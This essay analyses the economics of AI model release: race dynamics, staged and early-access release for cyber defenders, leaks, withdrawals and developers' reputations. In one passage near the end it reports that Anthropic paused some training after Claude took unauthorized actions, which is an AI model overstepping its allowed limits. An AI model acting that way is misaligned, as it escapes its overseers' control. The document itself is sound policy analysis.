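Suppose deployment costs 10, a safe system is worth 100 to whichever side deploys it first and nothing to the other, and an unsafe system causes each side a loss of 200. With a probability p = 0.5 that the system is safe, deploying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 200 = −100. Each side therefore prefers to go first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If an unsafe system caused each side a loss of 2,000 instead, deploying would be worth −960 and letting the rival deploy −1,000, so going first would still be better by 40. This loss cancels out of the comparison because both sides suffer it whichever one deploys.

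Tan calls the cases in which this happens the suicide region. With these numbers, a side will race for any prize worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value for that side only if the prize is worth more than 220. Someone who counted both sides' losses would want a prize of at least 420.

If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60. Tan leaves this outcome out because he assumes the race has begun and the rival will deploy anyway. He contrasts his result with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which covers the moment before a race begins, when both sides can still choose restraint. In that study, cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the gain from being first. The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint would lead the other to hold back too. If it would, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason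 for restraint.

The assumption also matters for Tan's claim that lesser disasters, or "warning shots", will not stop the race. He argues that such a disaster would only raise both sides' estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, and that this estimate cancels out. But both sides might also learn that their systems are less likely to be safe than they thought. That probability, *p*, does not cancel out, because nobody wins the prize with an unsafe system. If *p* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 20 to 100. Tan accepts that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

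A warning shot could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose one side thinks its system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Going first then appears to reduce everyone's expected loss by 0.1 × 200 = 20, and by more if the catastrophe would be worse. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, though at most one of them can be right that his company is the safest.

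Tan proposes that whoever deploys first should post collateral and forfeit it if an independent body has not certified the system as safe. To close the suicide region, the collateral must be twice one side's loss from a catastrophe, or 400 in the example, because it has to compensate both sides. He concedes that nobody could post that much for global ruin, but smaller sums would still discourage haste, and the full amount might be feasible for disasters that people would survive. Alternatively, the sides could agree to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 48% of it.

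The argument applies less well to ordinary releases. When criminals use one company's voice model for fraud, the victims suffer, and perhaps the company does too, but its rival loses little. The harm therefore doesn't cancel out, and a developer that must pay for it has a reason to let the rival release first.

### How much a head start is worth

Tan's result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, but the market for AI models has not worked that way so far. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long, and open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Customers also mix models. On Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in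 April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If customers can come back as easily as they left, a rival that releases first may gain a few weeks of sales without capturing the market.

But easy switching also makes delay expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in six months, a two-month stage like the one between Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 uses up a third of that time. Nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Losing even one of them to a faster rival could outweigh what a developer gains by staging.

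A lead might last much longer if AI systems began to build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If developers believe that, they may behave as though the winner takes everything, even if it turns out to be false.

Rivals are also seldom equal, though the table assumes they are. A developer with a four-month lead can run a limited release for two months and still reach the wider market first. Qi concludes that a faster firm will rush more because the slower one cannot threaten to overtake it. This is hard to accept, because a firm under no threat has less reason to hurry. Tan argues more plausibly that a leader can put safety first as long as it is sure its rival is far behind.

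In one extension of Qi's model, the slower firm can also publish its weights, which brings in no direct revenue but weakens the leader's hold on customers. Qi explains Meta's release of its Llama models this way, since Meta could profit from its social media and advertising businesses instead. A leader that expects this may hurry to sell its model first. Competition can thus lead even a firm with no hope of winning the race to publish its weights, the least reversible kind of release.

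Finally, the table is based on each developer choosing without seeing what the other does. In practice, a rival that is staging would notice a full release within hours and could respond by opening its own model to everyone. Suppose a full period's head start is worth 40 but the rival needs only a quarter of a period to respond. Releasing first would then gain about 10, less than the 25 from staging. Shortened tests are much harder for a competitor to detect, so haste may do more damage in testing than in the visible stages of a release.

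### What developers say about their rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause training or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on (quoted in Qi). Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

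This competitor clause makes sense for a single developer, which loses least by pausing when it is far ahead. But if every developer adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race, even if all of them wanted to. In the earlier example, where half of the use moves to an equally harmful rival, withdrawal still prevents half the harm. Kaplan's remark that stopping alone helps nobody is therefore true only if rivals replace the missing model completely.

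Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to TechCentral.ie, the company warned in the prospectus that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

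A September draft of the prospectus argued that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. This is close to the reasoning Tan warns about, because a company that accepts this argument can treat falling behind as a danger to everyone.

Companies routinely list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning about competitors is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to lose by being careful. A company's actions under pressure are more informative. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 proved popular with users, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* reported that the company paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents to do so. A rival's release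 can therefore change a developer's plans within weeks. This episode doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety tests, although Qi relays claims from people in the industry that managers overruled employees who asked for delays.

The pressure to keep up with rivals evidently does not settle every release decision. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5.

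### How developers could keep staging

Developers release new models several times a year, so each can punish a rival that stops staging. Suppose both stage every release until one of them releases fully, after which neither stages again. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to the next release compared with this one. With *g* = 40, staging forever is worth 25 / (1 − *d*), whereas releasing fully is worth 40 now and 0 afterwards. Staging is worth at least as much if *d* is at least 0.375, so even rather impatient developers could keep staging. If *g* were 100, *d* would have to be at least 0.75.

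The threat of punishment works only if developers expect to compete again. A developer that expects one release to decide the race permanently has no later profits to protect, so repeated play gives the least protection in the contest Tan fears most. Cooperation can also break down by mistake, for example if one company thinks a rival has skipped a stage when the rival has only finished it early.

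A developer can also promise to stage its release only if its rival does. In the table, this gets it 25 if the rival accepts and 0 if the rival refuses, whereas an unconditional promise can leave it with −15. The conditional promise has to be binding, because each developer would still prefer to break it once the other had complied.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve, in a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman and Musk agreed. thezvi reports that, according to the October prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

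Ten days after Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that the slowdown should apply to future models that can fully automate AI research. The release is consistent with that position, but it also shows that a general agreement to slow down has little binding force until companies settle which models it covers and what each company must do. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, which went beyond what its prospectus had led investors to expect.

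Any such agreement needs a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Large training runs are relatively easy to detect because they need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies make. Outside evaluators could check what cannot be learned from tracking chips, such as whether a company finished its tests before widening access. Tan expects verification to calm a race while everyone is far from the goal, but to make it more dangerous near the end, because a side that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the prize.

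Customers could remove some of the pressure by paying more for a carefully released model. If staged release brought in an extra 15 from such customers, it would be worth 40 in the example, and a rival could no longer gain by releasing fully. Anthropic told investors in its September draft that it expected the market to reward safe and reliable systems, but Dagens PS notes that the draft also described safety work as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return. Customers would also need a way to distinguish developers that tested their models thoroughly from those that only released them slowly.

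## Early access for defenders as a game against attackers

Attackers and defenders of computer systems compete to find the same software flaws, and a model that can find flaws helps both. A developer can influence this contest by choosing who gets the model first.

### Why equal access favours attackers

Suppose a criminal and the maker of a hospital record system get the same new model at the same time, and both use it to find the same flaw in the system. The criminal needs only one attack that works, but the maker has to write a repair, test that it doesn't break anything else and send it to every hospital that uses the system. Each hospital then has to install it, perhaps on hundreds of machines that staff need all day. The criminal may well finish first. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, says attackers have an advantage because they "only need to find one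 chink in the armor".

Security researchers already try to give defenders a head start by reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and commonly waiting 90 days before publishing it. This works less well if attackers can find the same flaw themselves with an AI model. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) warn that the costs of attack and defence may favour attackers. They expect the risk over the next few years to depend partly on who has the most advanced tools.

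### A game with a defensive window

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of such a tool as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by committing to a defensive window. The defender gets the new model at once, while the attacker has to use the previous one until the window closes. If the window is zero, both get the new model immediately. The developer can also withhold it from both for all 48 weekly rounds of the game.

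The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three flaws. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw, and a better model makes the attempt more likely to succeed. The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out. The repair then takes another nine weeks to reach every user. The attacker must find the flaw and build a working attack, though it can also learn what it needs from a repair the defender has sent out. Once the attack works, the attacker can use it every week, but it does less damage as more users install the repair.

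The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains. Landolt and colleagues solve it backwards from the last week to find the damage to expect from each possible window. The developer then chooses the window that maximises

defender welfare − 0.05 × weeks of delay

Defender welfare is the damage from attacks plus a small penalty for each step the defender takes, expressed as a negative number. One unit is the damage from one week of attack on a flaw that no user has repaired.

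The chance of success at each step determines how long the step takes. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an attack. The attacker therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks, to find the flaw, write the repair, test it and send it out. The same arithmetic with the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, gives the other figures in this table, which covers a single flaw and ignores attacks based on the repair:

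| Access | Weeks until an attack works | Weeks until the repair goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The defender works equally fast in the last two rows. The window helps by keeping the attacker slow, so the repair goes out first on average.

In the full game, giving both sides better models barely helps the defender. As the shared model improves from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defender welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, defender welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

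An early-access window predictably helps the defender in this game, because an attacker can hardly do better with a weaker model. The more useful results concern how much the window helps and whether the benefit is worth the delay.

### How long the window should last

For Mythos Preview, the best early-access window is 24 weeks when there are two flaws. It raises defender welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release, and the penalty for delay is 0.05 per week, or 1.2 in total. With only one flaw, each side can give it full attention, and the best window is 12 weeks.

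Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. In the game, a repair takes nine weeks to reach everyone, so a nine-week window would fully protect users only against flaws that the defender repaired on the first day. But the real head start was longer for some defenders, since several of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement. It also didn't end completely when Fable 5 came out, because a real attacker would still have had to get past Fable 5's safeguards, whereas the attacker in the game gets every capability when the window closes.

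The figure of 24 weeks depends heavily on how much harm a week's delay is assumed to do. Nobody has measured that harm on the same scale as damage from cyberattacks, and Landolt and colleagues say they could not base their value for it on public data. They tried a range of values and found that the best window gets shorter as the assumed harm increases.

They also assume that the developer counts the defender's entire loss as its own. A developer that counted only a quarter of it (λ = 0.25) would value the protection from a 24-week window at 0.25 × 3.48 = 0.87. This is less than the 1.2 lost through the delay, so the developer would prefer immediate release to that window, though it might still accept a shorter one.

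The estimates of what each model can do are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, play five experts, including a defensive specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert turned published test results into weekly chances of success. For each of four moves from an older model to a newer one, the researchers then drew 150 random sets of chances based on the spread of the five estimates. An early-access window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest figure for Mythos Preview.

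This support is weaker than it sounds because five roles played by one language model are likely to share its mistakes, so the spread between them probably understates the uncertainty. The draws also cover only the game with one flaw and keep the cost of delay fixed. Even the attacker's lead under equal access depends on the estimates. For GPT-4o, the arithmetic used in the table above gives 39 weeks for an attack and 35 for a repair, so the defender finishes first. The attacker finishes first with later models because, in these estimates, those models improved more at building attacks than at writing and testing repairs.

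### What defenders did with early access

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox, and reported that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws the model found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

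The 271 repairs did not necessarily prevent 271 attacks, since attackers might never have found many of the flaws. *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs* also notes that some were weaknesses in one layer of the browser's defences, which an attacker would have had to combine with others. Mozilla argues that the flaws in a browser are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If so, even a short period of early access could bring lasting protection, though programmers will keep adding new code with new flaws.

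Firefox is also a favourable case because Mozilla writes the software, tests the repair and sends the update to users itself. Responding to Mozilla's announcement in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can repair flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, have found this harder. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of only 97 repairs, according to company figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some of the reports were probably recent, but Anthropic also acknowledged in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair flaws. A longer window would help these projects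 only if they had enough people to use it.

The best evidence so far on the effects of early access comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026), which compares 13 organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. In the six months after the launch, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They took no longer than before to repair flaws that outsiders reported. When the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China, over a shorter period, the increase in disclosures was only about 40% and less certain.

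Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but also no fall in the number of flaws they did exploit. This doesn't refute Landolt and colleagues, who predict that a 24-week window would reduce attack frequency by about a fifth. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a change that small. He also points out that attackers had done most of the preparation for those months' attacks before the launch. If early access does reduce attacks, the effect may take longer to appear.

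### Why defenders need both time and a reason to use it

The defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* always does its best. A real bank has to pay for security work, and it may do too little if its customers would bear most of the loss from a breach. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) adds this problem. In its model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, and the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach.

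A defensive window gives the bank time to search before the attacker gets the model. How hard the bank searches depends on its liability, the share of the harm it must pay for. With no liability, it has little reason to spend money on the search, even if it has time. Full liability gives it a reason to search, but without a window it has to race the attacker from the first day.

Gans shows that partial liability can be better than full liability, even though full liability would make the bank weigh the whole harm. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws soon, it hurries to find one first, so the bank's extra spending may exceed the harm it prevents.

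The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gans. A breach does 100 of harm, and the bank can spend either 10 or 16 on security. It spends 10 if it is liable for half the harm and 16 if it is liable for all of it.

| Policy | Bank spends | Chance of breach | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No window, half liability | 10 | 30% | 40 |
| No window, full liability | 16 | 26% | 42 |
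| Window, half liability | 10 | 20% | 30 |
| Window, full liability | 16 | 10% | 26 |

Without a window, the extra 6 of spending reduces the chance of a breach only to 26%, because the attacker responds by hurrying. If the attacker didn't react, the chance would fall to 20%. Full liability is therefore worse than half. With a window, the attacker can't hurry because it doesn't have the model yet, so full liability is better. Gans likewise finds that the best level of liability never falls as the window gets longer, and that full liability is best once the window is long enough.

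Delay also hurts everyone else who wants the model. Suppose broad access is worth V to them, a window reduces that value by 10%, and withholding the model prevents all the harm but eliminates all the value. Immediate release with half liability is then worth V − 40, and a window with full liability is worth 0.9V − 26. Withholding is best if V is below about 29, a window is best between 29 and 140, and immediate release is best above 140. Gans finds that any of the three can be best in his model too. When broad access is more valuable, both a shorter window and weaker liability may make sense.

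He also finds that if AI makes both sides better at searching, an early-access window becomes worthwhile in more situations but doesn't need to last longer, perhaps because defenders can also work faster. The results in *The Oracle's Gambit* are consistent with this. When there is one flaw, the typical best window is 25 weeks for the move from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini and 12 weeks for the move to Mythos Preview.

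Unlike the attacker in Gans's model, the attacker in Landolt and colleagues' game works every week at no expense, so it cannot hurry. The game therefore leaves out the main drawback Gans finds in strong incentives, and also the danger that attackers who foresee a window will quickly use the flaws they already know. Gans derives his results for a bank that starts with little exposure to attack, and they may not hold for one with decades of neglected software.

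In Gans's model the bank is liable, whereas λ in the earlier examples is the share of harm that the AI developer bears. If a policy makes only the developer pay, the developer could offer a long early-access window that the banks then waste.

### Leaks, rivals and defenders left outside

A window protects defenders only while attackers lack the model. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, mentions reports that people used Mythos without authorisation despite the tight restrictions. If every attacker got the model on the first day, a 24-week window would give the early group no advantage over immediate release and would still mean a loss of 1.2. With the game's numbers, the window is worthwhile as long as the probability of such a leak is below about two-thirds. A leak to a single gang would weaken the case for waiting less.

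A leak is worse for defenders outside the early group, who would still have the old model while attackers had the new one. *The Oracle's Gambit* estimates that these defenders would need about 13 weeks to send out a fix, while attackers would need 7 weeks to build an attack.

Admitting more defenders leaves fewer without access but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.2% chance of leaking the model during the early-access window, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 50 organisations and 33% with 200. Anthropic faced roughly this choice in June 2026, when it gave access to about 150 organisations beyond its first partners.

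The game also has only one developer, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GRC Report's *BIS Warns Frontier AI Is Giving Cyber Attackers a Cheaper Way In* describes the two models' abilities as similar, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on a test of expert-level security tasks. Mosk cites another test, ExploitBench, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. OpenAI also restricted risky security uses in the public version. Anthropic's early-access window therefore probably gave defenders less protection once GPT-5.5 was out, but how much less depends on which test better measures the models' abilities and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

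If two developers have equally capable models, an early-access window for one model works only if the other developer also holds back its release. With the game's numbers, a developer that waits 24 weeks gains 3.48 − 1.2 = 2.28 if its rival also waits, and loses 1.2 if the rival releases at once. Each should wait if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt over withdrawing a faulty model. If releasing first would also win more than 2.28 from the rival, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both release immediately.

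Open-weight models also limit how long early access can give defenders an advantage. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. An early-access window of 24 weeks lasts about five and a half months, so attackers might be able to download a comparable model before the window ends.

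Neither paper's model includes defenders without early access, though some of the benefit may still reach them. Mosk followed independent researchers who are paid for finding flaws in companies' software and did not have Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. But attackers can also change targets, so smaller companies may suffer more if the largest become harder to attack.

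### Why withdrawal does not restore the window

Suppose a developer releases such a model to everyone, sees attacks increase and withdraws it from everyone. Both sides return to the previous model, so neither has better tools than the other. Based on the figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the attacker's lead on flaws that nobody has found yet falls from about 3.1 weeks to 1.5. Under a defensive window, the defender would have been ahead by 1.5 weeks.

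Withdrawing a model can help attackers who have already found a flaw. Suppose an attacker has a working attack, and the software's maker has found the flaw but not begun the repair. Writing, testing and sending out the repair takes about 6.9 weeks on average with the newer model, Mythos Preview, and 8.6 with Opus 4.6. Withdrawing Mythos Preview therefore gives the attacker almost two more weeks before the repair starts to reach users.

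A developer can avoid this by withdrawing the model from the public while letting vetted defenders keep it. This restores defenders' advantage in finding new flaws, as long as attackers have no equally capable model. Withdrawing it this way is easier for a developer that already offers separate versions, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But defenders the developer has not vetted also lose access, possibly in the middle of repairs.

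## What withdrawal does to a developer's reputation

The examples so far have used a fixed number for the withdrawal cost, K, but part of it depends on what outsiders infer from the withdrawal. Suppose a company recalls a pram that has not yet hurt anyone. Parents could reasonably conclude either that the company makes bad prams or that it would rather lose money than risk an injury.

When a developer withdraws an AI model, customers may decide that the model was worse than the developer claimed and start to doubt the developer's other products. They may also decide that the developer is willing to accept losses for the sake of safety. That willingness matters to a customer such as a hospital, which cannot inspect a model itself and needs a supplier that will act when something goes wrong.

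### When each inference prevails

An act signals a company's character if a different kind of company would find it too expensive to imitate. These numbers are illustrative and extend the earlier example. A model is certainly harmful and has one period of sales left, in which it would earn 100 and do 600 of harm. Withdrawal would prevent all of that harm but cost the developer 150 through broken contracts and departing customers.

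A developer is either careful, counting half the harm as its own (λ = 0.5), or careless, counting none of it. Outsiders cannot tell which and think each equally likely. Being known as careful is worth 200 in future business, so at even odds a developer's reputation is worth 100. A developer loses 120 if news comes out that its model was faulty.

A careless developer that withdraws the model gives up 100 in profit and another 150 in contracts and customers. It could gain at most 200 in reputation, so it keeps selling. Outsiders who see a voluntary withdrawal can therefore conclude that the developer is careful.

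If the fault was secret, a careful developer that withdraws the model loses 120 in reputation by revealing the fault and gains 100 by proving that it is careful. Its reputation ends up 20 lower than if it had kept quiet, since outsiders learn very little from a model that stays on sale. If the fault was already public, the developer has lost the 120 either way. Withdrawing then proves that it is careful, while continuing to sell reveals that it is careless, so its reputation is 200 higher if it withdraws.

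| Situation | Effect of news about the model | Effect of news about the developer | Reputational part of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret fault, voluntary withdrawal | −120 | +100 | 20 |
| Public fault, voluntary withdrawal | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| Secret fault, forced withdrawal | −120 | 0 | 120 |
| Public fault, forced withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret fault, but a careless developer would also withdraw | −120 | 0 | 120 |

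A forced withdrawal does not show what the developer would have chosen on its own. The US government intervened before Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the suspension was poor evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Outsiders could learn more from it about the government. That month, cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected such interventions and that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

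The last row of the table covers acts that are easy to imitate, such as dropping a model that was losing money. OpenAI also gave up fairly little when it rolled back its unpopular GPT-4o update. A careless company might well have done the same, so the rollback revealed little about OpenAI's character.

### When the withdrawal cost is negative

Under the withdrawal rule, a developer should withdraw a model if K is less than πλrH − B. If attackers have kept half of what they need from the model, reversibility is 0.5 and the careful developer's threshold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 600 − 100 = 50. Withdrawing would lose it 150 in contracts and customers, which is more than 50, so a developer that ignored its reputation would keep selling.

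If the fault is public, the reputational gain of 200 reduces K to 150 − 200 = −50, and the developer should withdraw. If the same fault is secret, K is 170 and the developer should keep selling. A journalist who exposes the fault can therefore change the developer's best choice without changing the model or the harm it does.

Imitation limits how negative K can become. Suppose contracts and customers account for a loss of only 50, so a careless developer loses 150 in total by withdrawing and would now gain from imitating a careful one. Take 60 developers with publicly faulty models, half of them careful. All 30 careful developers withdraw, and careless ones join them until the reputation they gain is worth no more than the 150 they lose, which happens when 10 have joined. Outsiders then know that 30 of the 40 developers that withdrew are careful, so withdrawing gives each of them a reputation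 worth 0.75 × 200 = 150. When developers lose less by withdrawing, more of them withdraw, but withdrawal becomes weaker evidence that they are careful.

### Why developers may hide faults or raise false alarms

Suppose a developer keeps a fault secret, and let *d* be the probability that outsiders later discover the fault and learn that the developer knew about it. If they do, the developer loses 120 for the fault and another 100 because outsiders no longer think it might be careful. The reputational part of K for a secret fault is therefore 20 − 220*d*.

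Once *d* is above 1/11, or about 9%, silence is the worse choice for the developer's reputation. But the developer also wants to avoid the other losses from withdrawal, so with a threshold of 50 it should keep quiet until 170 − 220*d* falls below 50, which happens when *d* is above about 55%. This gives it a reason to keep *d* low. It might avoid tests that could confirm its suspicions, settle complaints privately or restrict what outside evaluators can see.

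The same incentive can lead a developer to delay withdrawal. A developer that discovers a fault may hope to repair it quietly. If the repair fails, the developer has to admit both the fault and its silence about it, so waiting longer becomes more tempting. Meanwhile, more people use the model, and withdrawal would prevent less of the total harm.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused parts of its training and disclosed this only some time later. Anthropic said it had paused because it needed time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models. That reason is plausible, and late disclosure does not prove concealment. But until outsiders knew about the pauses, they could neither credit the company for them nor question them.

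If withdrawing models improves a developer's reputation, the developer may do it too readily. Suppose it withdraws every model that has a 5% chance of being harmful. On average, 19 out of 20 of these models will be safe. Customers may then stop acting on its warnings, including the warning about a model that is harmful. A developer could also present the routine retirement of an old model as a sacrifice for safety.

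Some observers already discount developers' warnings. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* lists alarms going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and notes that every 2026 alarm on its list came around the time of a product launch or fundraising event. It acknowledges having no proof that anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence of a motive, because these companies launch products and raise money so often that a warning will nearly always fall close to one of these events. It may still make the next warning harder to believe.

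### Promises made before release

A developer can reduce the harm to its reputation from withdrawing a model by announcing in advance what would make it do so. Suppose the maker of a tutoring model promises to close it to children if an outside auditor finds that more than 1 in 10,000 conversations encourage self-harm. If the auditor finds 2 in 10,000 and the company closes the model to children, parents will know roughly how serious the problem is. Without the promise, they would have to guess how serious a fault would make a company give up revenue, and they might imagine something much worse.

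The promise also makes inaction more damaging. If the auditor is certain to publish what it finds, *d* is 1 and the reputational part of K falls from 20 to −200. In the example with a threshold of 50, this drop leads the developer to withdraw a model it would otherwise have kept selling. A careless developer may refuse to make the promise, because it would later have to give up revenue or break its word in public, so a careful developer can gain some trust at launch by making it.

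This works only if outsiders can check whether the developer has met its own conditions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend its pause of 30 November 2026 beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A Tech Trenches post objects that Anthropic alone decides what is satisfactory. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training the next model, or will see when training begins. The post does accept that something was delayed, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

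Outside evaluators help more if they can publish what they find. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing data and interviewing staff about the pace of development. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the redactions may protect legitimate trade secrets, but outsiders are less likely to learn of a fault if the evaluator that finds it cannot publish it.

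A published trigger can also be too easy for others to set off. If a developer promised to withdraw a model after 1,000 complaints, a rival or a prankster could file them. A developer that can revise its promise at will may also drop it when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause.

### Hidden quality and deliberate silence

In the signalling argument, customers' beliefs change once, when the developer withdraws a model. Buhai models beliefs that change continually as a company improves its product. A single number, the state, represents the product's technical quality and reputation. The state drifts up and down at random, and only the company can see it. Everyone else relies on noisy reports that the company publishes from time to time, such as test results. Buyers adopt the product when their estimate of its state rises above a cutoff.

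The company can change the state with a cheap, reversible patch or a costlier pivot, such as moving to a new base model. It patches the product when the state falls to a lower trigger, pivots when the state rises to an upper one, and waits in between. At each trigger, the value of continuing unchanged equals the value after the upgrade minus the upgrade's cost. This produces the long quiet periods, small fixes and occasional major changes that Buhai sees in AI releases.

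The company also controls how often it publishes. Close to a trigger, it announces a short pause in publishing. Because buyers know about the pause in advance, they do not take the lack of news as a bad sign. Their estimate then moves predictably instead of jumping with each report, and the company upgrades exactly at the trigger instead of sometimes waiting. The theory predicts that companies will publish less just before a major release and much more when it happens. It also predicts that debt will hardly affect the timing of patches but may distort the timing of pivots. These predictions are proposed tests, and the argument for them is mathematical.

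The model covers upgrades, not withdrawals. In the model, an upgrade affects buyers' beliefs only through later reports, whereas customers notice a withdrawal immediately. The model also assumes that a company's hidden type does not affect how its product changes over time. Its buyers are trying to learn about the product, not about the company's willingness to give something up for safety. It therefore covers only the first of the two inferences.

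Two of its ideas still apply. The first is that buyers have a cutoff, so the harm a withdrawal does to a developer can rise suddenly. Suppose a bank will use a developer's models only if it thinks they are at least 80% likely to be reliable. The developer keeps the account if a withdrawal lowers the bank's estimate from 95% to 85%, but loses it if the estimate falls from 85% to 75%. A developer whose buyers are already near their cutoff therefore has more reason to hide a fault.

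The other is the difference between announced and unexplained silence. If a developer told customers that it would release no safety figures for two weeks while it investigated an incident, and said when it would report, they would have less reason to suspect the worst. But in the model silence harms nobody, whereas customers still using a faulty AI model may need a warning during those two weeks.

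### Evidence from recalls of other products

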